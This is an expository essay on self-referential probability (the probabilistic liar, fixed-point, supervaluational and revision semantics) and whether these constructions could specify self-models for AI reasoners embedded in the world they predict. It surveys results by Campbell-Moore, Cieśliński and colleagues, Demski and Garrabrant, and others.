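# Whether semantics for self-referential probability can supply self-models for embedded AI reasoners

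## Reasoners that assign probabilities to claims about their own probabilities

Self-referential probability, a topic in philosophical logic, concerns formal languages containing sentences that refer to their own probability, such as a sentence that is true exactly if its probability is below 1/2. These sentences cause problems for probability theory much as the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") does for theories of truth. In response, logicians have built semantics for these languages. A semantics is a rule that determines which sentences of a language are true and, in this case, what probability each has.

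The topic matters for AI because a system that acts in the world may have to form beliefs about itself, including beliefs about its own beliefs. It is an open question whether a designer can use the logicians' constructions to determine what those beliefs should be, and the answer depends largely on what the beliefs are expected to do.

### Reasoners inside the world they predict

An embedded reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, so its own beliefs and actions are among the facts it must predict. Standard models of rational choice leave this out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He watches the screen and presses the buttons, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She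 is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and the action she takes is another fact about her surroundings.

A well-known formal counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI does not occur in any of the environments it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. They argue that a general AI would presumably need to be aware that it exists within the universe and that its computations obey the laws of physics.

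Unlike Alexei, Emmy therefore needs a self-model, the part of a reasoner's beliefs that concerns its own beliefs, computations and future actions. An everyday example is a coding system that must estimate whether it would succeed at a job before choosing to attempt it or pass it to a person. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models for this estimate on 1,140 Python tasks, then had them do the tasks. All the models tested could see the tasks when they made their estimates, but they were wrong about themselves and overestimated their success rates.

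The need is greater when something else is predicting the reasoner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its own choice as separate from the world will defect. An agent that knows it faces a copy can expect the copy to choose as it does, and so may cooperate. Either way, each agent needs a view about itself to predict its opponent, so each prediction contains the other. The paper concludes that agents should predict their own actions along with everything else they observe.

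### How a sentence comes to be about its own probability

Stating beliefs about beliefs exactly requires a formal language. The languages considered here treat probability, understood as degree of belief, as a predicate of sentences, just as "is prime" is a predicate of numbers. Each sentence φ has a code number, written ⌜φ⌝, and the language contains formulas such as P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 1/2, which is true if φ has probability at least 1/2. Logicians call probability type-free when a single predicate applies to every sentence of the language, including sentences that contain that predicate.

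The reason for choosing a predicate is that it can express general claims. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief". This involves the claim that Chris gives some sentence, no matter which, a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner that models other reasoners will often want to express claims of this kind.

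Self-reference then arrives uninvited, by way of the diagonal lemma, the device behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The lemma guarantees, for any formula F(v) with one free variable, a sentence δ such that arithmetic proves δ ↔ F(⌜δ⌝). The construction is short. Arithmetic can define a function sub(m, n) which takes the code m of a formula and returns the code of the sentence one gets by putting the number n in place of the formula's variable. Take the formula F(sub(v, v)), let a be its code, and let δ be the sentence F(sub(a, a)). To find the value of sub(a, a), put a for the variable in the formula whose code is a. The outcome is F(sub(a, a)), which is δ. So sub(a, a) is the code of δ, and δ holds exactly if F holds of its own code. Now let F(v) be "it is not the case that v has probability at least 1/2". The lemma delivers the probabilistic liar, π:

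π ↔ ¬(P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2)

Leaving out the negation gives the probabilistic truth-teller, which is true if and only if its own probability is at least 1/2. Any language with this predicate and enough arithmetic already contains both sentences.

Sentences like π can also arise in everyday situations. Campbell-Moore gives an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't fake this. More precisely, she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. "Alice will get the promotion" therefore behaves like π. The structure is the same if we replace Alice with an AI system and her boss with a program that reads the system's confidence and acts on it.

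The truth-teller also has a counterpart. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt could stop her from doing a handstand. In Carr's version, the student's chance of success equals her confidence. Campbell-Moore adds a threshold, so that the student will manage the handstand if and only if she believes to degree at least 1/2 that she will. Her confidence supports itself, unlike Alice's, which undermines itself. Cases like Alice's can also arise without a threshold. Carr gives the example of an out-of-work actor who auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate and is more likely to get it if he expects to fail, because then his fear is real.

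### The clash between coherence and introspection

Two requirements on a reasoner's probabilities seem harmless. The first is coherence, which means that the probabilities obey the standard axioms. If a coherent reasoner is certain of arithmetic, it gives the same probability to any two sentences that arithmetic proves equivalent, and it gives probability 0 to the negation of any sentence that has probability 1. The second is the introspection principle, which requires the reasoner to be certain of its own probabilities. If it gives φ a probability of at least r, it gives probability 1 to the sentence "φ has probability at least r". If it gives φ a probability less than r, it gives probability 1 to the negation of that sentence. This requirement seems modest for a machine, since a program can look up a number it has stored.

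No reasoner can meet both demands on π. Write p for the probabilities the reasoner actually assigns, and suppose first that p(π) is at least 1/2. By introspection, the reasoner is certain of this, so p(P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2) = 1. By coherence, p(¬(P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2)) = 0. But arithmetic proves that this negation is equivalent to π, so p(π) = 0, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose instead that p(π) is below 1/2. By introspection, the reasoner is certain that π does not have probability at least 1/2, so p(¬(P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2)) = 1. Since ¬(P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2) is equivalent to π, p(π) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. So p(π) can be neither at least 1/2 nor below it, and the reasoner cannot assign π any probability.

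The same steps lead to a different problem for the truth-teller. If its probability is at least 1/2, it must be 1, and if its probability is below 1/2, it must be 0. Both values are consistent, and neither demand favours one over the other.

Requiring less than perfect introspection does not necessarily restore consistency. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, set out a minimal system of type-free probability in which anything the system proves has probability 1. They show that the system becomes inconsistent if we add even the weak principle that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. Their proof uses a sentence that is true if and only if its own probability is not 1. As they point out, the proof needs the principle as an axiom, so that the reasoner is certain of the principle as well as conforming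 to it. The result leaves room for a reasoner that in fact always knows its own certainties but is not certain that it always does.

Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction without any introspection principle of this kind. He starts from the principle that one should give no credence to a conjunction "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". Then the conjunction "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" has credence 0. Its second half is equivalent to L, so "L and L" has credence 0, and so does L. But L is true if the rational credence in L is 0, so this proves L, and a sentence with a proof should not have credence 0. The argument uses neither proof by contradiction nor the law that every sentence is either true or not true, which are usually blamed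 for the liar paradox. Schechter's subject is ideally rational credence, which is not quite the same as a particular machine's record of its own probabilities. Still, a designer who gives up perfect introspection but keeps this much weaker principle has not avoided contradiction.

Several constructions give type-free languages a consistent interpretation, but each has some drawback. In one of them, for example, a sentence may have an interval of values instead of a single number.

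### Two ways to keep π out, and how Alice brings it back

A simpler option is to use a language in which π cannot be written. One way to do this is to build a hierarchy of languages, as Alfred Tarski did for truth. The bottom language, L₀, has no probability predicate. L₁ has a predicate for the probabilities of sentences of L₀, L₂ has another for the probabilities of sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. Since each predicate applies only to sentences from lower levels, no sentence can be about its own probability. But the hierarchy replaces the single notion of probability with many. Campbell-Moore objects that ordinary speech has no such hierarchy, and Schechter adds that on such a view no rational credence function behaves as expected over the whole language. This is awkward for a self-model because, whichever predicate the reasoner uses to describe its beliefs, some of those beliefs will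 involve sentences from levels too high for the predicate to apply to.

The other way is to make probability an operator. An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, to form a longer one, such as "the probability of φ is at least r". Operators can be nested, so introspection can at least be stated. Because the operator applies to sentences rather than to their code numbers, the diagonal lemma does not apply to it. But the operator lacks the generality that made the predicate attractive. "All tautologies have probability 1" can be replaced by an infinite list of separate axioms, but "Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief" cannot. This generality is hard to restore, because quantifiers over sentences, as they are usually read, quickly amount to a truth predicate, which brings back self-reference.

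Either language might do for a reasoner whose beliefs don't affect the facts, but Alice's beliefs affect whether she gets the promotion. We can describe her situation in the operator language by adding the fact that she will get the promotion if and only if she does not give her promotion a probability of at least 1/2. If Alice knows this, she gives both sides of the equivalence the same probability. The derivation above needed only that equality, so both of its cases still hold when "Alice will get the promotion" replaces π.

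The hierarchy does not avoid the contradiction either. Its syntax excludes the self-referential sentence, but the boss recreates the same pattern as a fact about the world. "Alice will get the promotion" is an ordinary sentence of L₀, her confidence in it belongs to L₁, and her certainty about that confidence belongs to L₂. If her L₂ probabilities agree with her L₁ probabilities on the sentences they share, as they should if they are all hers, the contradiction reappears one level up.

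One could reply that a rational person in Alice's position should never come to accept the stated equivalence. Even if this works for Alice, it does not work for π, because there the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic. Nor can a designer inspect sentences in advance and remove the dangerous ones, because a sentence's wording may not show that it is about itself. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate for Prime Minister named Smith, who says during the campaign that he does not have high credence in anything the man who will be Prime Minister says today. Smith is going to win, though he does not know it, so his remark is about itself.

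### Four tests of a usable self-model

A consistent interpretation of the language is one thing, and a self-model that a machine can use is another. A usable self-model should pass four tests:

1. It gives a definite output.
2. A machine can compute that output, or approximate it with a known error.
3. The output survives the reasoner's learning what it is.
4. The reasoner can base decisions on it.

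A definite output can be a single number, or an interval if the reasoner has a rule for using intervals. Giving no answer does not count, and neither does giving two incompatible answers with no way to choose between them, as happens with the truth-teller.

Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI that relies on a reflective oracle, a randomising device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same device. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses approach the oracle's answers, but there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and Hutter rightly count this as progress on AIXI, which nobody has shown to be limit-computable. However, a system that has to act by a deadline would still need an approximation with known error, so that it could take into account how far off its current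 guess might be.

Suppose an accurate self-model puts Alice's confidence in promotion at 0.3. The figure can be correct as long as she does not see it. Once she sees it, she can infer that her confidence is below 1/2 and therefore that she gets the promotion, so her confidence rises sharply. Schechter, following Adam Elga, distinguishes two things one might learn on being told that one's credence should be some number r: that r was right before one heard the news, or that r is still right afterwards. A forecast about a stranger only has to be right in the first sense, but a self-model has to be right in the second, at least in a system with access to its own outputs.

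Too much self-knowledge can interfere with decisions. The usual way to compare actions is by the conditional probability of each outcome given each action, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the action. If the reasoner is already certain that it will not take an action, this fraction is 0/0, so the method cannot be used to evaluate what the action would have brought.

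Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse failure. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement. The agent, given a long enough search, therefore finds the proof and takes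 the five dollars. Its self-model is definite, can be computed by a finite search, and stays the same when the agent knows it, because further reasoning does not correct the error.

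## The case for fixed-point and revision semantics as a specification

A specification states which outputs of a program are correct, but not how the program should find them. For a sorting program, it might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. The best argument for the logicians' semantics is that they could specify a self-model in this way. As π shows, a designer can set requirements that look harmless individually but that no reasoner could meet together. Building a model of the requirements shows beforehand that they are at least consistent, while a proof that they have no model shows that no reasoner can meet them all.

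Using these theorems to specify a machine's self-model goes well beyond what the logicians who proved them claim. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) expects languages that can express such probabilities to matter to formal epistemology and the philosophy of science. On AI, she reports only that Paul Christiano and his co-authors, who come from computer science, think self-referential probabilities might have a role in developing it. Cieśliński and colleagues do not mention AI and describe their results as groundwork.

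### Beliefs spread over possible worlds

Campbell-Moore's thesis describes four ways to interpret a type-free language, three of which start from a set of possible worlds. Each world has its ordinary facts and a measure, which represents how a reasoner in that world spreads its belief over all the worlds. In her example, someone draws a ball from an urn of 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each colour. In both the blue world and the red world, the reasoner puts weight 1/2 on each of those two worlds, so "the ball is blue" has probability 1/2. Since the reasoner gives no weight to the yellow world, it is also certain that this probability is 1/2.

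The measures settle nested statements like this one by starting with the innermost statement and working outward. This fails for π, which refers to itself and so has no innermost statement. Instead, we can guess any assignment p of probabilities to sentences at each world, and use it to work out which sentences are true where. We then compute new probabilities, Θ(p), from the measures. The new probability of a sentence at a world is the total weight that the world's measure gives to the worlds where the sentence is true. If Θ(p) = p, the guess was right, and p is a fixed point.

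Often there is no fixed point. If the reasoner is introspective, meaning that it gives all its weight to worlds where it has the same measure, a fixed point would satisfy both coherence and the introspection principle, and π makes that impossible. A designer might respond by giving up introspection. For example, if there are two worlds and the reasoner in each is certain that it is in the other, π can be true in the first world and false in the second. In the first world, the reasoner is certain that it is in the second, so it gives π probability 0, which makes π true. In the second world, it is certain that it is in the first, so it gives π probability 1, which makes π false.

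This reasoner copes with π by being wrong about itself, but another sentence, γ, leads to a contradiction. Campbell-Moore takes the idea from the logician Vann McGee. γ is true if and only if the reasoner lacks certainty at some level, where the first level is being certain of γ, the second is being certain that it is certain of γ, and so on. Suppose γ is false. Then the reasoner has certainty at every level, so it is certain, of each level, that it has certainty there. With finitely many worlds, a reasoner that is certain of each claim in an infinite list is also certain of all of them together. The reasoner is therefore certain that it has certainty at every level, which means it is certain that γ is false. But by the first level it is certain of γ, which is a contradiction, so γ must be true. This argument works in every world, so γ is true in all of them. The reasoner is then certain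 of γ, certain that it is certain, and so on, which makes γ false.

So there is no fixed point over any structure with finitely many worlds, introspective or not. The theorem also covers infinite structures whose measures are countably additive, the standard condition that lets a reasoner that is certain of each claim in an infinite list be certain of them all. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether a fixed point can exist without this condition. The finite case is already useful to a designer, because it shows that a reasoner distinguishing only finitely many possibilities cannot give every sentence a single probability that fits the facts about its own beliefs, even if it is allowed to be mistaken about itself.

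### Settling only what is forced

Her first construction, which generalises Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, drops the requirement that every sentence have a truth value and a single probability. For each world, we keep a list of the sentences settled as true there. A sentence is settled as false if its negation is on the list. All the lists start empty, and in each round we add the sentences that the current lists force to be true.

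The fixed-point construction settles sentences in rounds, starting with ordinary facts. It settles "φ has probability at least r" as true at a world if the worlds where φ is already settled true have a total weight of at least r. It settles the sentence as false if the worlds where φ is settled false have a total weight of more than 1 − r, because the probability of φ must then be below r however the other worlds turn out. Suppose φ is settled true in one world, settled false in a second and open in a third, each with weight 1/3. Then "φ has probability at least 0.3" is true and "φ has probability at least 0.7" is false. "φ has probability at least 0.5" stays open because it depends on the third world.

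Compound sentences follow the strong Kleene rules. For example, "A or B" is settled as true once either part is, settled as false once both parts are, and open otherwise. The lists only grow, so they eventually reach the least fixed point, possibly after infinitely many rounds, where nothing is left to add.

Now run π through the process. By the diagonal construction, π is itself a sentence of the form "it is not the case that this sentence has probability at least 1/2". The rules therefore give two conditions at each world:

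- π becomes settled true if the worlds where π is settled false weigh more than 1/2.
- π becomes settled false if the worlds where π is settled true weigh at least 1/2.

Both weights start at 0, so neither condition holds and the first round adds neither π nor its negation. The weights therefore stay at 0 in every later round, and π is never settled in any world. A sentence's lowest possible probability is the weight of the worlds where it is settled true, and its highest is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is settled false. For π these are 0 and 1, so π keeps the whole interval from 0 to 1.

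Leaving π unsettled is the only consistent answer for an introspective reasoner. Suppose a fixed point settled π as true at some world. By the first condition, the reasoner there would give more than half its weight to worlds where π is settled as false. An introspective reasoner has the same measure at every world it gives weight to, so the first condition would also hold at those worlds and π would be settled as true there. Some worlds would then have π settled as both true and false. The same reasoning rules out settling π as false.

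The truth-teller also stays open if all the lists start empty. But if we start with either the truth-teller or its negation on the lists, the process reaches a consistent fixed point. The construction thus distinguishes π, which has no consistent settled value, from the truth-teller, which has more than one, and a designer would want to handle these two faults differently.

The fixed-point semantics also assigns intervals only to sentences that never reduce to ordinary facts. Campbell-Moore proves that every sentence expressible in the operator language gets the same value it has in that language, after a number of rounds that depends only on how deeply its statements about belief are nested. Even a sentence with an interval can be partly settled. If a coin is fair, "the coin lands heads or π" has the interval from 1/2 to 1, since it is settled true in the heads world and open in the tails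 world.

This construction gives up part of classical probability theory. Classically, "π or not π" has probability 1, but under the strong Kleene rules it is open wherever π is, so it also gets the interval from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore shows that the lower ends of the intervals still behave as probabilities for a weaker logic in which "π or not π" is not a law, and the upper ends for one in which "π and not π" is not always false. A more practical problem is that the construction lacks the conditional probabilities that a reasoner needs to compare actions, and Campbell-Moore doubts that one could add them in the strong Kleene style. A designer who adopted these intervals would have to supply a substitute for conditional probabilities and a rule for acting on an interval as wide as π's.

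### Several probability functions at once

The supervaluational construction keeps classical logic by using a set of assignments instead of a single assignment. The set is stable if applying Θ to every assignment in it gives back the same set.

If a reasoner knows all the ordinary facts and its own mind, only one world is possible for it. When an assignment gives π a probability below 1/2, π is true, and Θ returns probability 1. When it gives π at least 1/2, π is false, and Θ returns 0. Θ therefore maps 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and the stable set of values for π is {0, 1}.

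The values need not be extreme. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1/10 chance that her boss will promote her however she comes across, and a 9/10 chance that he will follow his usual rule. If her confidence is below 1/2, she gets the promotion in both cases, so Θ returns 1. If it is at least 1/2, she gets it only in the first case, so Θ returns 0.1. Her stable set is {0.1, 1}. Campbell-Moore uses the same numbers in an example about a basketball free throw, adapted from the philosopher Michael Caie.

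Every assignment in a stable set obeys the classical axioms, so "π or not π" has probability 1 in each. The set as a whole has to represent the reasoner's state, rather than our uncertainty about which member is correct, because each member is wrong by its own standards. Philosophers already use sets of probability functions to model people whose evidence is too limited to support exact numbers, and Campbell-Moore offers π as a new reason to do so. Many philosophers want such a set to include every mixture of its members, but she advises against this because it would add values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4, which Θ never returns for π in this example.

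These calculations follow one sentence at a time, and over a single world they do not extend to the entire language. Suppose some non-empty set were stable for all sentences. Any member p₀ is Θ(p₁) for some member p₁, which is Θ(p₂) for some member p₂, and so on. With one world, a sentence has probability 1 under an assignment exactly if it is true under the next one in this list. So γ is false under an assignment exactly if it is true under all the later ones. If γ were false under some pₖ, it would be true under pₖ₊₁ and every assignment after that, which would make it false under pₖ₊₁, a contradiction. So γ is never false. But then it is true under every assignment after p₀, which makes it false under p₀, another contradiction. Over a single world, therefore, only the empty set is stable for all sentences.

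A designer can avoid this problem by specifying less, using finitely many worlds and a finite list of sentences whose truth depends only on ordinary facts and on the probabilities of sentences in the same list. Only finitely many patterns of truth are then possible, so applying Θ repeatedly must end in a cycle, and the assignments in the cycle form a stable set. The sentence π makes up such a list by itself, but γ belongs to no such list because its truth depends on infinitely many other sentences. The construction can therefore specify values for any finite set of interdependent self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs, which may be all that a designer needs.

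### Revision in place of a fixed point

Revision theories start with some assignment, compute another from it, and continue past every finite stage, without requiring the assignment to stop changing. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb began one such theory for probability, which Campbell-Moore extends. In Leitgeb's theory, a sentence's probability at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which the sentence was true.

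Start by giving π probability 0. This is below 1/2, so π is true at stage 0. At stage 1 it has been true at one stage out of one, so its probability is 1 and it is false. At stage 2 it has been true at one stage out of two. Its probability is 1/2, which still counts as at least 1/2, so it is false again. At stage 3 the share is 1/3 and π is true. The sequence continues:

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2, 4/9, …

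From stage 2 onwards, the value at every even stage is 1/2, and the value at stage 2k + 1 is k/(2k + 1). Whenever the share is 1/2, π is false, which lowers the share to just below 1/2. π is then true, which raises the share back to 1/2. The shortfall at stage 2k + 1 is 1/(4k + 2), which shrinks towards 0, so the sequence approaches 1/2. Starting from 1 changes only the first two values.

Campbell-Moore requires each limit stage, which comes after an endless run of earlier stages, to summarize those stages. For π, this gives probability 1/2 at the first limit stage, which makes π false, so there is a mismatch even at the limit. Classical logic and the ordinary axioms of probability still hold, but no stage is clearly the correct one. Countable additivity can also fail. Campbell-Moore notes that Leitgeb's construction ends with a formula for which "some number satisfies this" has probability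 1, although "one of the first n numbers satisfies this" has probability 0 for every n.

Campbell-Moore interprets the value of 1/2 for π as a "semantic probability" rather than a degree of belief, although it looks like a sensible degree of belief for a reasoner that cannot settle π either way. Semantic probability is closer to a degree of truth and may measure how paradoxical a sentence is. Cieśliński and colleagues likewise distinguish work on semantic probability from their own subject, rational belief. This version uses no set of worlds, so nothing in it represents what a reasoner is unsure of. If a coin has landed heads, "the coin landed heads" is true at every stage and gets probability 1, whether or not the reasoner has seen the coin. A self-model built this way would need another source for its ordinary beliefs.

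Her other version does represent belief, because it returns to worlds and measures. It applies Θ at each step. As a result, π alternates between 0 and 1 without ever settling, and Alice's confidence alternates between 0.1 and 1. These values also make up the stable sets of the supervaluational construction. A program that kept correcting its confidence using its latest estimate would behave like this, so a designer who plans to let a system update on its own forecasts has reason to worry about such swings.

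The probability of π alternates between 0 and 1, so it has no ordinary limit, and another rule must set its value at a limit stage. One of Campbell-Moore's proposals uses Banach limits, which generalise ordinary limits and also assign values to sequences that don't converge. Any Banach limit of 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 1/2, because shifting the sequence by one place swaps the zeros and ones, and a shift must not change a Banach limit. But if π has probability 1/2 at a limit stage, it is false there, so Θ returns 0 at the next stage and the alternation starts again.

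The constructions also differ on sentences other than π:

| Construction | π | π or not π | Heads or π (fair coin) | Truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke-style, least fixed point | interval 0 to 1 | interval 0 to 1 | interval 1/2 to 1 | interval 0 to 1 |
| Supervaluational | {0, 1} | {1} | {1/2, 1} | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |
| Revision by relative frequency | approaches 1/2 | 1 | 1 if the coin landed heads; approaches 1/2 if tails | 0 or 1, depending on the start |
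| Revision over worlds | alternates between 0 and 1 | 1 | alternates between 1/2 and 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the start |

This table does not give designers a single answer for π. The case for the semantics as a specification rests more on what they show about general principles, and introspection is the clearest example.

### Introspection with a truth predicate

The introspection principle requires certainty about π's probability, and coherence then produces a contradiction. Campbell-Moore argues that the idea behind the principle is sound and that the trouble lies in how we state it. She adds a predicate T to the language, for "is true", and restates the two halves of the principle like this:

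- If T⌜P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r⌝, then P(⌜P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r⌝) = 1.
- If T⌜¬(P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r)⌝, then P(⌜¬(P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ r)⌝) = 1.

If it is *true* that φ has probability at least r, or true that it does not, the reasoner is certain of that fact. The original principle had the same consequents but did not have the truth predicate T in its antecedents.

The least fixed point of the Kripke-style construction becomes an ordinary classical model if T applies only to the sentences that are settled true. π's lowest probability is 0, so in this model it is not the case that π has probability at least 1/2. The original principle would require the reasoner to be certain of that, and the contradiction would follow. The restated principle requires this certainty only if T applies to the sentence "it is not the case that π has probability at least 1/2". T does not apply to it, because it was never settled, so the principle requires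 nothing and the contradiction does not follow.

The best evidence that this restriction is not ad hoc is a theorem. Campbell-Moore proves that the restated principle holds in all models based on a given set of worlds and measures exactly when those measures are introspective, in a slightly weaker sense than the one above. The ordinary principle has the same property in the operator language, where there is no self-reference to cause problems. So the restated principle still requires what a designer wanted from introspection, namely that the reasoner knows how it distributes its belief over the worlds.

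In the Kripke-style models, the same effect is possible without T, by requiring certainty only when a probability is definitely at least r or definitely below r. Campbell-Moore prefers the version with T because it also works with other theories of truth, including revision theories. The strategy comes from the philosopher Johannes Stern, who argues that we should use a truth predicate, rather than predicates for necessity or belief, to move between a sentence and its name.

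The restatement moves the difficulty to the theory of truth. No consistent theory can make "φ is true" equivalent to φ for every sentence, and here the equivalence has to fail for π. In the classical model just described, π holds because its probability is not at least 1/2, but "π is true" does not hold. Campbell-Moore also proves that a probability operator and a truth predicate can together replace the probability predicate, if we read "the probability of φ" as "the probability that φ is true". This simplifies design, because a system could use the well-understood operator for its own probabilities and confine all the dangerous self-reference to the rules for T.

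Machines raise a harder problem. An introspective reasoner whose state is an interval or a set of functions should be able to recognise that this is its state, and a program can look up the lower end of an interval as easily as a single number. Once the language can refer to lower ends, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that is true if and only if its own lower end is below 1/2, and full introspection about lower ends leads back to the contradiction. Campbell-Moore credits Jack Spencer with raising this problem for the supervaluational version and leaves it to future work. Until someone solves it, a machine that follows the restated principle knows its settled beliefs but lacks complete knowledge of its own memory.

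### Self-reference as a stress test

Few systems will ever need to assign a probability to π, but Campbell-Moore argues that self-referential sentences are worth studying as a stress test for theories of probability. A general principle about rational belief is supposed to hold for all sentences, so if it fails for π, it is false as stated and may fail elsewhere too. Engineers have another reason to care, because in classical logic inconsistent axioms prove everything. A system that reasons from an inconsistent theory of its own beliefs can therefore derive any claim, including false ones about which actions are safe.

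Several attractive principles fail the test, including one about trusting others. Suppose a designer wants system A to defer to a better forecaster, B. The principle says that if A learns that B gives a sentence probability at least 1/2, A should do the same, and if A learns that B does not, A should give it less than 1/2. Now let β be a sentence that is true if and only if B does not give β a probability of at least 1/2. If A gives β positive probability, then A's probability for β conditional on B not giving it at least 1/2 is 1, because that condition is equivalent to β. The principle requires it to be less than 1/2. If A gives β probability 0, then A is certain that B gives β at least 1/2, so A's probability for β conditional on that is also 0. The principle requires it to be at least 1/2. Campbell-Moore points out that this argument does not require introspection, and that A and B can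 be different agents. Forecasters whose published figures change what people do can create real cases with the same structure.

A principle of self-trust also leads to contradiction. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought it uncontroversial that one's probability for φ, given that this probability is exactly a, should be a. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this principle cannot be an axiom of even a minimal type-free theory. They use a sentence λ that is true if and only if its probability is less than 1. If "λ has probability 1" had positive probability, the principle would make λ certain on that condition, but λ would then be false. So "λ has probability 1" has probability 0. This sentence is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ has probability 1. Because we have now proved "λ has probability 1", it should itself have probability 1, which contradicts the result that it has probability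 0.

Working with worlds and measures also exposes an error that does not involve paradox. Before a fair coin toss, a reasoner gives heads probability 1/2 and is certain that it does. By the standard formula for conditional probability, the probability that it is certain of heads, given heads, is 0, because it knows that it is not certain of heads. But if it learns that the coin landed heads, it will be certain of heads. The formula describes the reasoner's present beliefs on the supposition of heads, whereas a self-model usually has to predict what the reasoner will believe after it learns something. Campbell-Moore defines a second kind of conditional probability, which updates the measures before evaluating the sentence and gives 1 here. The two kinds agree whenever the sentence being evaluated is not about probabilities, so a designer who tested a system only on such sentences would not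 notice the difference.

### Axioms without a chosen model

A reasoner could hold a set of axioms about its probabilities and accept whatever follows from them, without adopting any one of these models. Campbell-Moore gives axioms for her Kripke-style models and proves that they are true in every such model. But deriving everything the models have in common also requires a rule for inferring that every number has a property from infinitely many premises, one for each number. A program can use the axioms but cannot apply this rule.

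Cieśliński and colleagues keep single-valued probabilities and classical logic throughout. They call their minimal system RKf. It adds the following to a standard theory of the rational numbers:

- No sentence has more than one probability, and probabilities lie between 0 and 1.
- A purely mathematical statement has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- The probability of "not φ" is 1 minus the probability of φ.
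- The probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of "φ and ψ", and it is no lower than the probability of either part.
- From a proof of φ, one may infer that φ has probability 1.

The last rule also covers sentences that are themselves about probability. RKf does not pick a value for π, but it does constrain the reasoner's beliefs about that value. Since π is provably equivalent to "π does not have probability at least 1/2", the two must have the same probability, so

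P(π) = 1 − P(P(π) ≥ 1/2).

A coherent reasoner that gives π probability 0.3 must therefore give 0.7 to the false claim that it gives π at least 1/2, and one that gives π probability 0.8 must give only 0.2 to the same claim, which is then true. The best it can do is give π exactly 1/2, in which case it gives the truth about itself probability 1/2. A designer can see from this how much self-knowledge about π a coherent reasoner has to give up.

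Cieśliński and colleagues show that the system is safe to reason with, in the sense that all its theorems are true on some interpretation that leaves arithmetic unchanged. In their proof, they repeatedly revise which sentences count as true and keep those that eventually stay true. Adding an axiom for countable additivity gives a stronger system that is still consistent. But for some property, the stronger system proves of each individual number that it has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. The argument is a variant of McGee's. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this result "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and advise against using the stronger system.

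Few further axioms about self-knowledge are compatible with RKf. One compatible axiom is that if the reasoner is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. The general claim that everything the system proves has probability 1 is not compatible. RKf proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0, so with the general claim added, the system could conclude that it does not prove "0 = 1". It would then have proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A reasoner can therefore follow the rule of giving probability 1 to whatever it proves without ever going wrong, but it cannot adopt as an axiom that it always follows this rule.

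## The case for ideal self-predicting agents built on fixed points

A fixed point can define an agent as well as interpret a language. An agent's predictions about itself affect what it does, and at a fixed point it does what it predicted. On this view, such an agent is an ideal that practical designs can approach. Statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating similarly, usually using methods that need less computation and judging them by how closely they match exact updating. Meulemans and colleagues hope their version could set a "gold standard" for agents that learn alongside other agents.

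These constructions give every sentence or event a single probability by relaxing the requirement of perfect self-knowledge exactly where π causes trouble.

### Self-knowledge up to any margin of error

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, replace the introspection principle with a slightly weaker one. As before, p stands for the probabilities the reasoner actually assigns and P for the predicate in its language. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

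if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

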